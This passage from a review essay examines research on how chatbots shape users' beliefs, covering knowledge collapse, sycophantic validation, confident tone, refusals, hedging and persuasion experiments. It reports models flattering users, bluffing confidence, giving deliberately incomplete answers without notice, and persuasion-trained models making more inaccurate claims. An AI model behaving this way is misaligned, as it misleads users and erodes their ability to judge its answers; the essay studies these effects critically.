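A source can also do damage by leaving things out. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn in the traditional way, by drawing a sample from the whole curve, or to use AI, which is cheaper but only offers samples from the middle. They can also do neither. What the public knows is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples, and the distance between that and the true curve is

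$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int \big(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2\,dx}$$

It is 0 if the curves $p$ and $q$ are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

In the model, people earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so exploring the tails becomes more profitable when everyone neglects them. Whether this incentive is enough to correct the neglect depends on the price of AI. After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 with no discount on AI, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last two distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, though by these rounded figures the last is more than four times the first.

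The size of the effect depends largely on two settings, the AI's cut-off and generational turnover. By default, the AI offers only knowledge within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which on a normal curve excludes about 45% of what there is to know. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, which excludes about 5%, the effect is minimal. Turnover happens every ten rounds, when a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be the full range and samples from that, so the losses compound. Without turnover, the tails get thinner but the distribution is stable and does not collapse. Faster learning about which samples are valuable also reduces the losses.

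Nobody has measured where real chatbots fall on this scale. Tuned models do repeat themselves, as they did with the river metaphors for time, but repeating a metaphor doesn't mean a model lacks knowledge. Users who ask for unusual theories or minority views can often get them. The formal model also doesn't distinguish narrowness caused by fine-tuning from narrowness already present after pretraining.

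In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe how knowledge could erode even if an AI's answers were accurate. When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about that patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If an AI gives her a good recommendation, she has less reason to make that effort, and without it she adds nothing to general knowledge. Since the AI draws on the same general knowledge, its recommendations eventually get worse too.

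*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that general knowledge keeps growing, and this collapse is unlikely, if professional standards or curiosity keep people working things out for themselves. Outcomes in other models also depend on what people do. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), diversity can either recover or disappear completely from the same starting point, depending on how costs change later. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which easy copying from an AI brought the population no lasting benefit unless people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a bad copy.

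### Sounding sure and having grounds

A source can be uniform in tone as well as content. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training for approval teaches a model to sound confident and knowledgeable whether or not it has evidence, because raters prefer fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know". DeVilling calls this "structural indifference" to truth, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which Liang and colleagues turned into an index.

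Good calibration doesn't help readers if every answer sounds equally sure, because they see a model's wording and not its internal probabilities. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and it sounds sure on 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader who knows these rates can be 87.5% confident in an answer that sounds sure and 25% confident in one that doesn't. If the model gets the same 70 right but sounds sure on all 100, its tone has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader can be only 70% confident in each answer.

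DeVilling's argument goes too far as a description of how models are trained. DeVilling claims that the signals used in RLHF don't encode truth at all, but presents no new data to support this. In the audit of Anthropic's preference data, raters were more likely to prefer truthful answers, other things being equal, and raters can check at least some of what they read. It is more accurate to say that their approval tracks truth imperfectly, especially on subjects they know little about.

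One reply is that developers can reward accuracy directly, and some already do. Olmo 3's training includes automatic checks on answers, and when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being right, it became more accurate and misled people far less. DeVilling also proposes rewarding "I don't know" when a model lacks evidence and penalising confident claims it can't support. The paper's objection is therefore to what developers reward, rather than to preference optimisation itself.

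Rewarding accuracy alone, as most benchmarks do, would still encourage guessing, so the reward also has to depend on the confidence the model expresses. One long-established option is the Brier score, which gives a penalty of $(c - o)^2$, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%, so it does better by stating its confidence honestly.

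This works for questions with a known answer. For most of what people ask chatbots, someone would first have to establish what the evidence supports and how strongly, and DeVilling acknowledges that measuring this is an open problem. There may also be a commercial cost. DeVilling cites earlier work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but made them seem less helpful.

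## Experiments with users: agreement, tone and trust

The formal models don't establish how much people discount what an agreeable chatbot tells them. Experiments can measure this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ in agreeableness or friendliness, then comparing users' opinions, confidence and trust. In nearly all the experiments below, researchers set the chatbot's manner with a system prompt. These experiments can therefore show how agreement or friendliness affects users, but not whether fine-tuning makes models agreeable or friendly.

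### Personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments on how an AI's verdict affects people's view of a dispute. In the first two, participants imagined being one party to a dispute, for example over household responsibilities, taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that party to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that party's behaviour. In the third, participants described a dispute from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. A system prompt instructed the model to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

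The table shows how much endorsement raised or lowered three ratings compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of asking the same source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
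| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the effect on people's belief that they were right was about 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the published confidence interval. The effect on their willingness to make amends was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both effects were larger for imagined disputes, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The letters are the closest measure to actual behaviour, though Cheng and colleagues didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologised in real life.

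The experiments had no neutral condition, so the estimates combine the effects of endorsement and criticism. In the live chat, people rated themselves about 5.2 on average after endorsement and 4.2 after criticism. If they would have rated themselves 4.7 without any advice, half of the gap would be due to the critical chatbot. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval.

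It is also unclear which chatbot was closer to the truth in the live chat. For the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict gives a rough standard, and endorsement moved people away from it. The researchers chose real conflicts that were ambiguous, and nobody had judged them. Some participants may have been right, in which case the critical chatbot was the misleading one. The live experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see their own conduct, but it gives less evidence that the endorsing chatbot made their judgment worse.

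The imagined disputes are an exception to the reliance on system prompts. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the endorsing replies were GPT-4o's own answers to the Reddit posts, and the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them as critical ones. An ordinary chatbot had therefore written the replies that misled people, although the researchers had picked disputes on which it disagreed with Reddit. Cheng and colleagues found that such disagreement is common when they tested 11 released models on 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

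In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the writer more and rated the advice more highly when they were told it came from a person, but the reply influenced their judgment of the dispute about equally in both cases. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore make people like it less without reducing its influence on them.

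### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views and others to one that challenged them. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the comparison groups included people who used a chatbot without special instructions and people who talked about pets.

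Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbot had the opposite effects. Extremity is an attitude's distance from the neutral midpoint, in either direction. It is a good measure of the effect of sycophancy because a sycophantic chatbot pushes supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions, so the average opinion may not change. The validating chatbot also made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

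Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, seem to contradict this. They had 200 people in the United States discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had a system prompt instructing it to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The "soft" sycophantic version was told to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently, and the "hard" one was told never to say that the user was wrong. The default version had no added prompt.

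People's opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.671). The table also shows how often each version answered correctly in a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Discussions in which the opinion changed | Discussions in which it moved away from neutral | Discussions in which confidence fell |
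|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the outcome measure. Counting how often opinions change treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "neutral". About three-quarters of the changes with the default version were moves away from neutral, compared with only about half with the objective version. Naveed and Fain also found that the objective version moved people 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals, on a five-point scale, than the default did. If most participants began by agreeing, which seems likely for these proposals, much of that movement would have been towards neutral.

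Sample size matters too. The smallest difference between two percentages that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$\Delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two percentages, written as fractions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of independent observations. Naveed and Fain had about 150 discussions per version. For moves away from neutral, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 14 percentage points, while the observed difference between the objective and default versions was 9. Detecting a 9-point difference reliably would take about 320 independent discussions per version. Each person also contributed up to three discussions, which were not fully independent, so the real shortfall is probably larger. The null result is therefore weak evidence that agreement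 has no effect on opinions.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues' challenging chatbot was designed to disagree with users. The other study's objective version was not, and it still validated the user in about half of its answers to a set of advice questions and similar prompts. Its smaller contrast between chatbots should produce a smaller difference between their users.

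The choice of topic may also have contributed. Many people have heard arguments about plastic bans, but someone who describes a private quarrel may have heard no other opinion on it except the chatbot's. Conversation length is a less convincing explanation. Naveed and Fain's discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, partly because an interface fault let some people stop early, but Cheng and colleagues got their largest effects from a single reply.

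The results on confidence are harder to reconcile. Average confidence rose by about 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. The odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with the objective version as with the default, which fits Rathje and colleagues' findings. However, the overall test narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple outcomes (p = 0.056). If agreement prevents falls in confidence, they should be rarest with the hard sycophantic version, but they were more common there than with the default. Chance could explain this, since the difference is only about nine discussions out of 150. Some people may also have found the constant agreement unconvincing.

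### Facts and compliments

An agreeable chatbot can validate the user, and it can also select facts that support the user's opinion. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts made users' opinions more extreme and certain, while the validation made people enjoy the conversation.

Two other experiments fit this finding. In Batista and Griffiths' 2-4-6 game, the choice of examples seemed to matter more than a flattering tone. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't vary these omissions separately, but it suggests how a reply could change someone's judgment without making a false claim.

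If this is right, training a model to stop complimenting users would make it less pleasant without removing most of its effect on their opinions. Training it to include the facts that count against the user's view would be more useful. In principle, a model could do this and remain warm.

### What users approve of

Naveed and Fain's participants liked the objective version least. After adjustment for topic and initial opinions, its ratings on five-point scales were 0.78 points lower than the default's for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between these ratings and the version's performance under pressure an *accuracy-approval gap*.

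The participants discussed policy questions that have no agreed answer, and the accuracy figures come from a different task. The name can therefore mislead, because the participants didn't choose wrong answers over right ones. Without pressure from the user, the four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test, at 53% to 54%. The gap therefore reflects how willing a model is to stand by its answer when a user disagrees, which makes it more accurate when the user is wrong and, it seems, less popular.

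The objective version's tone may also have lowered users' approval of it. Its prompt asked for respect but also told it to "skip unnecessary praise" and keep answers brief. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the model expressed it. The warm but firm prompt in *FIGS* suggests that a model can disagree and still be warm. Adding such a model to Naveed and Fain's experiment as a fifth version could show whether users would rate it as highly as an agreeable one.

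Neither sycophantic version of the model scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. Users may therefore reward agreement only up to a point, which the default model may already have reached. On one set of questions about contested views, the default took the user's side 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the hard sycophantic one.

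An experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, had a similar result for personal problems. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model in its default form. People who used the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

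Hall and Hart interpret the longer messages as a sign of greater mental effort, which is plausible, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and a relationship problem has no correct answer to check against. Naveed and Fain used a more objective outcome in a second study. They had 198 people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft sycophantic version, but the quality of the final emails hardly differed. The emails were simple, and most of the writers rated their English as advanced, so honest criticism may have had little to improve.

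In the studies by Hall and Hart, Naveed and Fain, and Batista and Griffiths, the default chatbot's effects were closer to those of an agreeable chatbot than to those of one that challenged the user or stood firm. This result doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it is the closest these experiments come to evidence about training, because the default behaviour is that of the model as its developer released it.

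The approval ratings show what a developer would reward by training on users' reactions, because users who rate a conversation straight afterwards are in much the same position as participants in these experiments. So are the Chatbot Arena voters in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit, who also favoured agreeable answers. The experiments also show that people like agreement in cases where it seems to make them more certain or less willing to apologise.

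### Trust in a chatbot that disagrees

In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants described the endorsing and critical chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Participants in both experiments seemed not to recognise that the agreeable chatbot was slanted in their favour.

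Users can reasonably trust a source somewhat less when it disagrees with them. Suppose a user is 90% sure of something and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A reliable chatbot would agree with her 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a useless one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should think it 62% likely to be reliable if it agrees with her and 26% likely if it disagrees.

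If the chatbot agrees with everyone, a second user who is 90% sure of the opposite would also hear agreement and raise her estimate that the chatbot is reliable to 62%. Both users would have updated correctly on the assumption that the chatbot was either reliable or useless, but they would not have considered that it might be sycophantic. A user could test for this by asking the same question again while pretending to hold the opposite opinion.

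People sometimes notice sycophancy. In a 2 × 2 experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it changed its stance to match the user's. Adopting the user's view made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lose trust, but made a neutral one seem more authentic and gain trust. The compliments may have made the change of stance look like flattery, while without them it could pass for honest persuasion. The experiment had about 56 people per condition, so this interaction needs replication. If the result holds, it supports Conlon and Schwardmann's idea that users correct for the sycophancy they expect, but only for the kind they can see. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes the effect as a possible way to manipulate people into trusting models beyond their abilities.

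### Friendly tone

Ibrahim and colleagues found in experiments that training a model to be warm can cause it to make more errors. A friendly tone could do further harm if it also made people more likely to believe those errors.

Liao and Sundar tested the effect of conversational style with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set, and it replied in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. The replies contained false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the information more credible in the conversational style, even when it was blatantly wrong. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening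 the usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch.

They also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could choose whether to click one, and some had no such option. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the group that had to click provides better evidence that checking itself reduces trust.

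Yazan (2026) found a similar but less direct effect of tone. A warm style increased people's reliance on a chatbot by making them more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. People continued to rely on the chatbot even when they could search the web or consult other AI sources. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer itself. Consulting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, but web search was not. However, participants chose what to consult, so the more careful ones may account for that pattern.

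These results appear to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, in which tone made no significant difference to how people judged a dispute. Half of the replies were in the style of a close friend and half in a neutral, machine-like style. One possible explanation is that people can assess advice about a quarrel because they know the story and have their own sense of fairness. They usually can't assess a medical claim this way, so they may rely on tone as a clue to competence. Another possible explanation is that the verdict in Cheng and colleagues' replies had such a strong effect that any effect of tone was hard to detect. An experiment that varied tone and accuracy independently, for both disputes and medical questions, could distinguish these explanations.

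### Refusals and partial help

Safety training also affects approval, because a refusal denies users what they want. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight answers to questions that could be harmless or harmful depending on the user's motive. For example, a request for classic jokes came from either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wanted to offend people. Participants read the motive, imagined it was theirs and rated an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance.

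Zheng and colleagues compared full help with four alternatives: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal with a suggestion of something safer, and partial help. Participants liked full help best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial help was the most popular alternative, and it lowered positive ratings, such as those for helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. The supposed motive had almost no effect on ratings, which depended most on whether the answer matched what participants expected. Even their views on what was ethical depended partly on the kind of answer they had just seen.

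In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a partial answer was deliberately vague or incomplete, with no notice that anything had been left out. They call this an "illusion of compliance". Developers should look closely at this definition before they train models to give partial help. Some people may have preferred the partial answers because they hadn't noticed that anything was missing, which would also make them less likely to look elsewhere. The experiment measured how people felt about the answers but didn't measure what they learned from them.

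Zheng and colleagues also scored the five kinds of answer with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial help below every kind of refusal, and several ranked a bare refusal first when the motive was harmful. The nine language models they tested seldom gave partial help. The training signal and users' approval mostly match on agreement, but they differ on partial help, and neither is a good guide to what would inform the user. Users might still prefer a partial answer to a refusal if the answer were labelled as incomplete, but the experiment included no such answer.

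## Experiments with users: facts, expressed certainty and persuasion

The experiments on agreement mostly measured opinions and approval, which have no correct value. Researchers can use factual questions to check whether people end up with more true beliefs.

### Learning about politics

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed about politics than search engines do (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). They first surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election. Depending on the question, 9% to 13% had recently used a chatbot for political information.

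In the experiment that followed, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The amount learned is

$$L = (\Delta T - \Delta F)_{\text{researched}} - (\Delta T - \Delta F)_{\text{not researched}}$$

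where $\Delta T$ and $\Delta F$ are the changes in agreement with true and false statements. Suppose agreement with true statements rises by 0.4 and agreement with false ones falls by 0.2 on the researched topics, while on the other topics agreement with true statements rises by 0.1 and nothing else changes. Then $L$ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Subtracting the second term removes changes that come from simply answering the questions twice.

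$L$ averaged 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The chatbot group learned 0.02 more than the search group (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13) and finished about two minutes sooner. Luettgau and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent because this interval contains the whole range they had defined as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05. The usual rule requires the interval to lie inside the negligible range instead. The data rule out a large difference, but chatbots could still teach people a third less than search engines, or 50% more.

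A second experiment, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to be sycophantic or persuasive. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user already believed, and the persuasive one argued for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned (a difference of 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12).

This seems to conflict with the finding that validating chatbots make political attitudes more extreme, but the study could easily have missed such an effect. It counted a change in extremism only when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" did not count. The published analysis also has no term for which side the persuasive chatbot argued, so successful persuasion in opposite directions would cancel out. The result is good evidence that these prompts didn't stop people distinguishing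 true statements from false ones, but weak evidence that the prompts didn't change opinions.

Studies in the United States have had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. A chatbot may do better than a static document. Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot they built using California's official voter guide with a digital version of the guide. Voters who had the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

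All these experiments used chatbots that had already been fine-tuned, so they can't show whether fine-tuning helped or hurt. They do suggest that, at least by 2024, the faults of tuned models hadn't made them worse than search engines, the main alternative for this kind of question. That comparison is already becoming outdated, because many chatbots now search the web and many search engines show AI summaries.

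### How sure the reader should be

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered questions from a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and a small version of GPT-4o answered questions from a trivia set. The study measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers or, for short answers, by the probability it gave to its answer being true. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

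On the multiple-choice questions, people thought the models were right much more often than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this gap. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% right, and participants may reasonably have expected a chatbot to do better.

This doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the models were more confident in the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants were only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities contained useful information that was missing from their explanations.

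A model's tone can mislead readers even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 45% confident in the other 40, of which 18 are right. If it explains every answer in the same assured tone, a reader might give each one a 90% chance of being right.

| | Answers | Right | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence | Reader's error |
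|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fairly sure | 60 | 54 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Model unsure | 40 | 18 | 45% | 90% | 45 points |
| All answers | 100 | 72 | 72% on average | 90% | 18 points |

Telling the reader that the model is right 72% of the time would make her confidence correct on average, but it wouldn't help her decide which answers to check. If she only has time to check 40 of the 100 answers and picks them at random, she will find about 11 of the 28 errors. If the model had marked 40 answers as uncertain, she would have found 22 by checking those.

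Fine-tuning can damage a model's internal calibration, as comparisons of base and tuned models have found. It can also remove the hedges that would have shown readers where the model was unsure.

### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the stated confidence and the length of the explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers became more confident as explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did slightly worse with the long version (54%) than with the bare phrase (57%), but this difference could easily be chance.

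If reward models favour length and training makes answers longer without making them more accurate, readers will probably trust those answers more than they should. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF leads models to write overconvincing explanations because people prefer detailed ones, but they didn't test this. Another explanation they offer is that a model tends to write whatever best supports an answer it has already given. Their procedure may have encouraged this on the multiple-choice questions, where the model had to explain an answer the researchers had already extracted.

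Readers responded sensibly to "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". The researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that reports its confidence honestly. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because most readers knew too little about the subject to replace an answer they doubted. On the questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

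### Hedges in the first person and in other languages

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the model hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on its wrong answers, though still too much. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that impersonal hedges don't work, but developers can't assume that a hedge will work however it is worded.

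Readers' reactions to hedging also depend on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual participants the test that Zhou and colleagues had used, in which people could rely on an answer or look it up. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English when prompted to express its confidence, but participants were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. Since hedging is normal in Japanese conversation, they may have read it as politeness. A training method that produced the right amount of hedging for English readers could therefore leave Japanese readers too confident in the model's answers.

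*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) measured how confident different phrases make a model seem. Seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages gave a lower and an upper limit for how confident each of 80 answers seemed. The ranges were wide, averaging 22 to 29 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as less confident.

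These ratings measure how sure the model seems, which can differ from how much the reader believes it. A Japanese speaker might recognise that a model sounds doubtful and still rely on it. This could explain why Japanese speakers did not read hedges as especially confident in Terranova and colleagues' study but often relied on hedged answers in Rathi and colleagues' study.

Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 base and tuned models from five families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning made the models' internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of the confidence they stated in words or percentages, probably because base models are bad at following an instruction to state their confidence. The common claim that tuning harms calibration therefore holds for these models' internal probabilities but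 not for their stated confidence.

Stated confidence was still poorly calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities were the best calibrated of the measures and stated percentages the worst. In a smaller test where models answered freely, the calibration error was 0.54 for average token probabilities and 0.49 for verbal hedges, which is far too large for the hedges to be of any use to a reader.

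### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political persuasion link training, text and belief more directly than most other research. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also used language models, which they validated against professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 claims that the persuading models made.

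The researchers used data from the first round of conversations for the persuasion training. In one method, they trained Llama models with SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. In the other, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind, then used it as a reward model to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. They tried each method alone and both together on a small and a large Llama.

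Choosing replies with the reward model made models more persuasive, but SFT did not. The reward model raised the small Llama's average change of opinion from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. This increase of about half is apparently the "51%" in the paper's abstract. Models that their developers had already tuned extensively gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

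The effect of prompting came mainly from one instruction. Telling a model to present facts and evidence produced an average change of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points produced by a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling did less well, and appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point.

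| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| SFT on persuasive dialogues (Llama) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Accuracy mostly fell as persuasiveness rose. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. In the conditions that combined the most persuasive features, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

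The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion depended more on how many claims a model made, whether or not they were true, and each extra claim was associated with a further change of about 0.3 points. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones.

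The table supports a narrower conclusion about training than the abstract, which says that methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. SFT was the only persuasion method that changed a model's weights, and it made the model more accurate but not more persuasive. The reward model changed only which reply the user saw, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. But choosing the best of 12 replies can raise the probability of any one reply at most twelvefold, while reinforcement learning can raise it far more. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward might therefore persuade and mislead people more, but the study did not test this.

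All of this training aimed at persuasion, so the 51% doesn't measure how ordinary training for helpfulness or safety affects users' beliefs. The difference between the two GPT-4o releases is more relevant to ordinary training, but attributing it to post-training assumes that OpenAI changed nothing else, and both releases had instructions to persuade. The researchers also measured agreement with a policy and didn't ask participants about the facts they had heard, so it is unknown how many of the inaccurate claims participants came to believe.

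### Comparison with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

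| Persuader | Average change of opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI also increased charitable donations more than human canvassers did. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for conversations with canvassers who had worked for a firm that fundraised for the charity.

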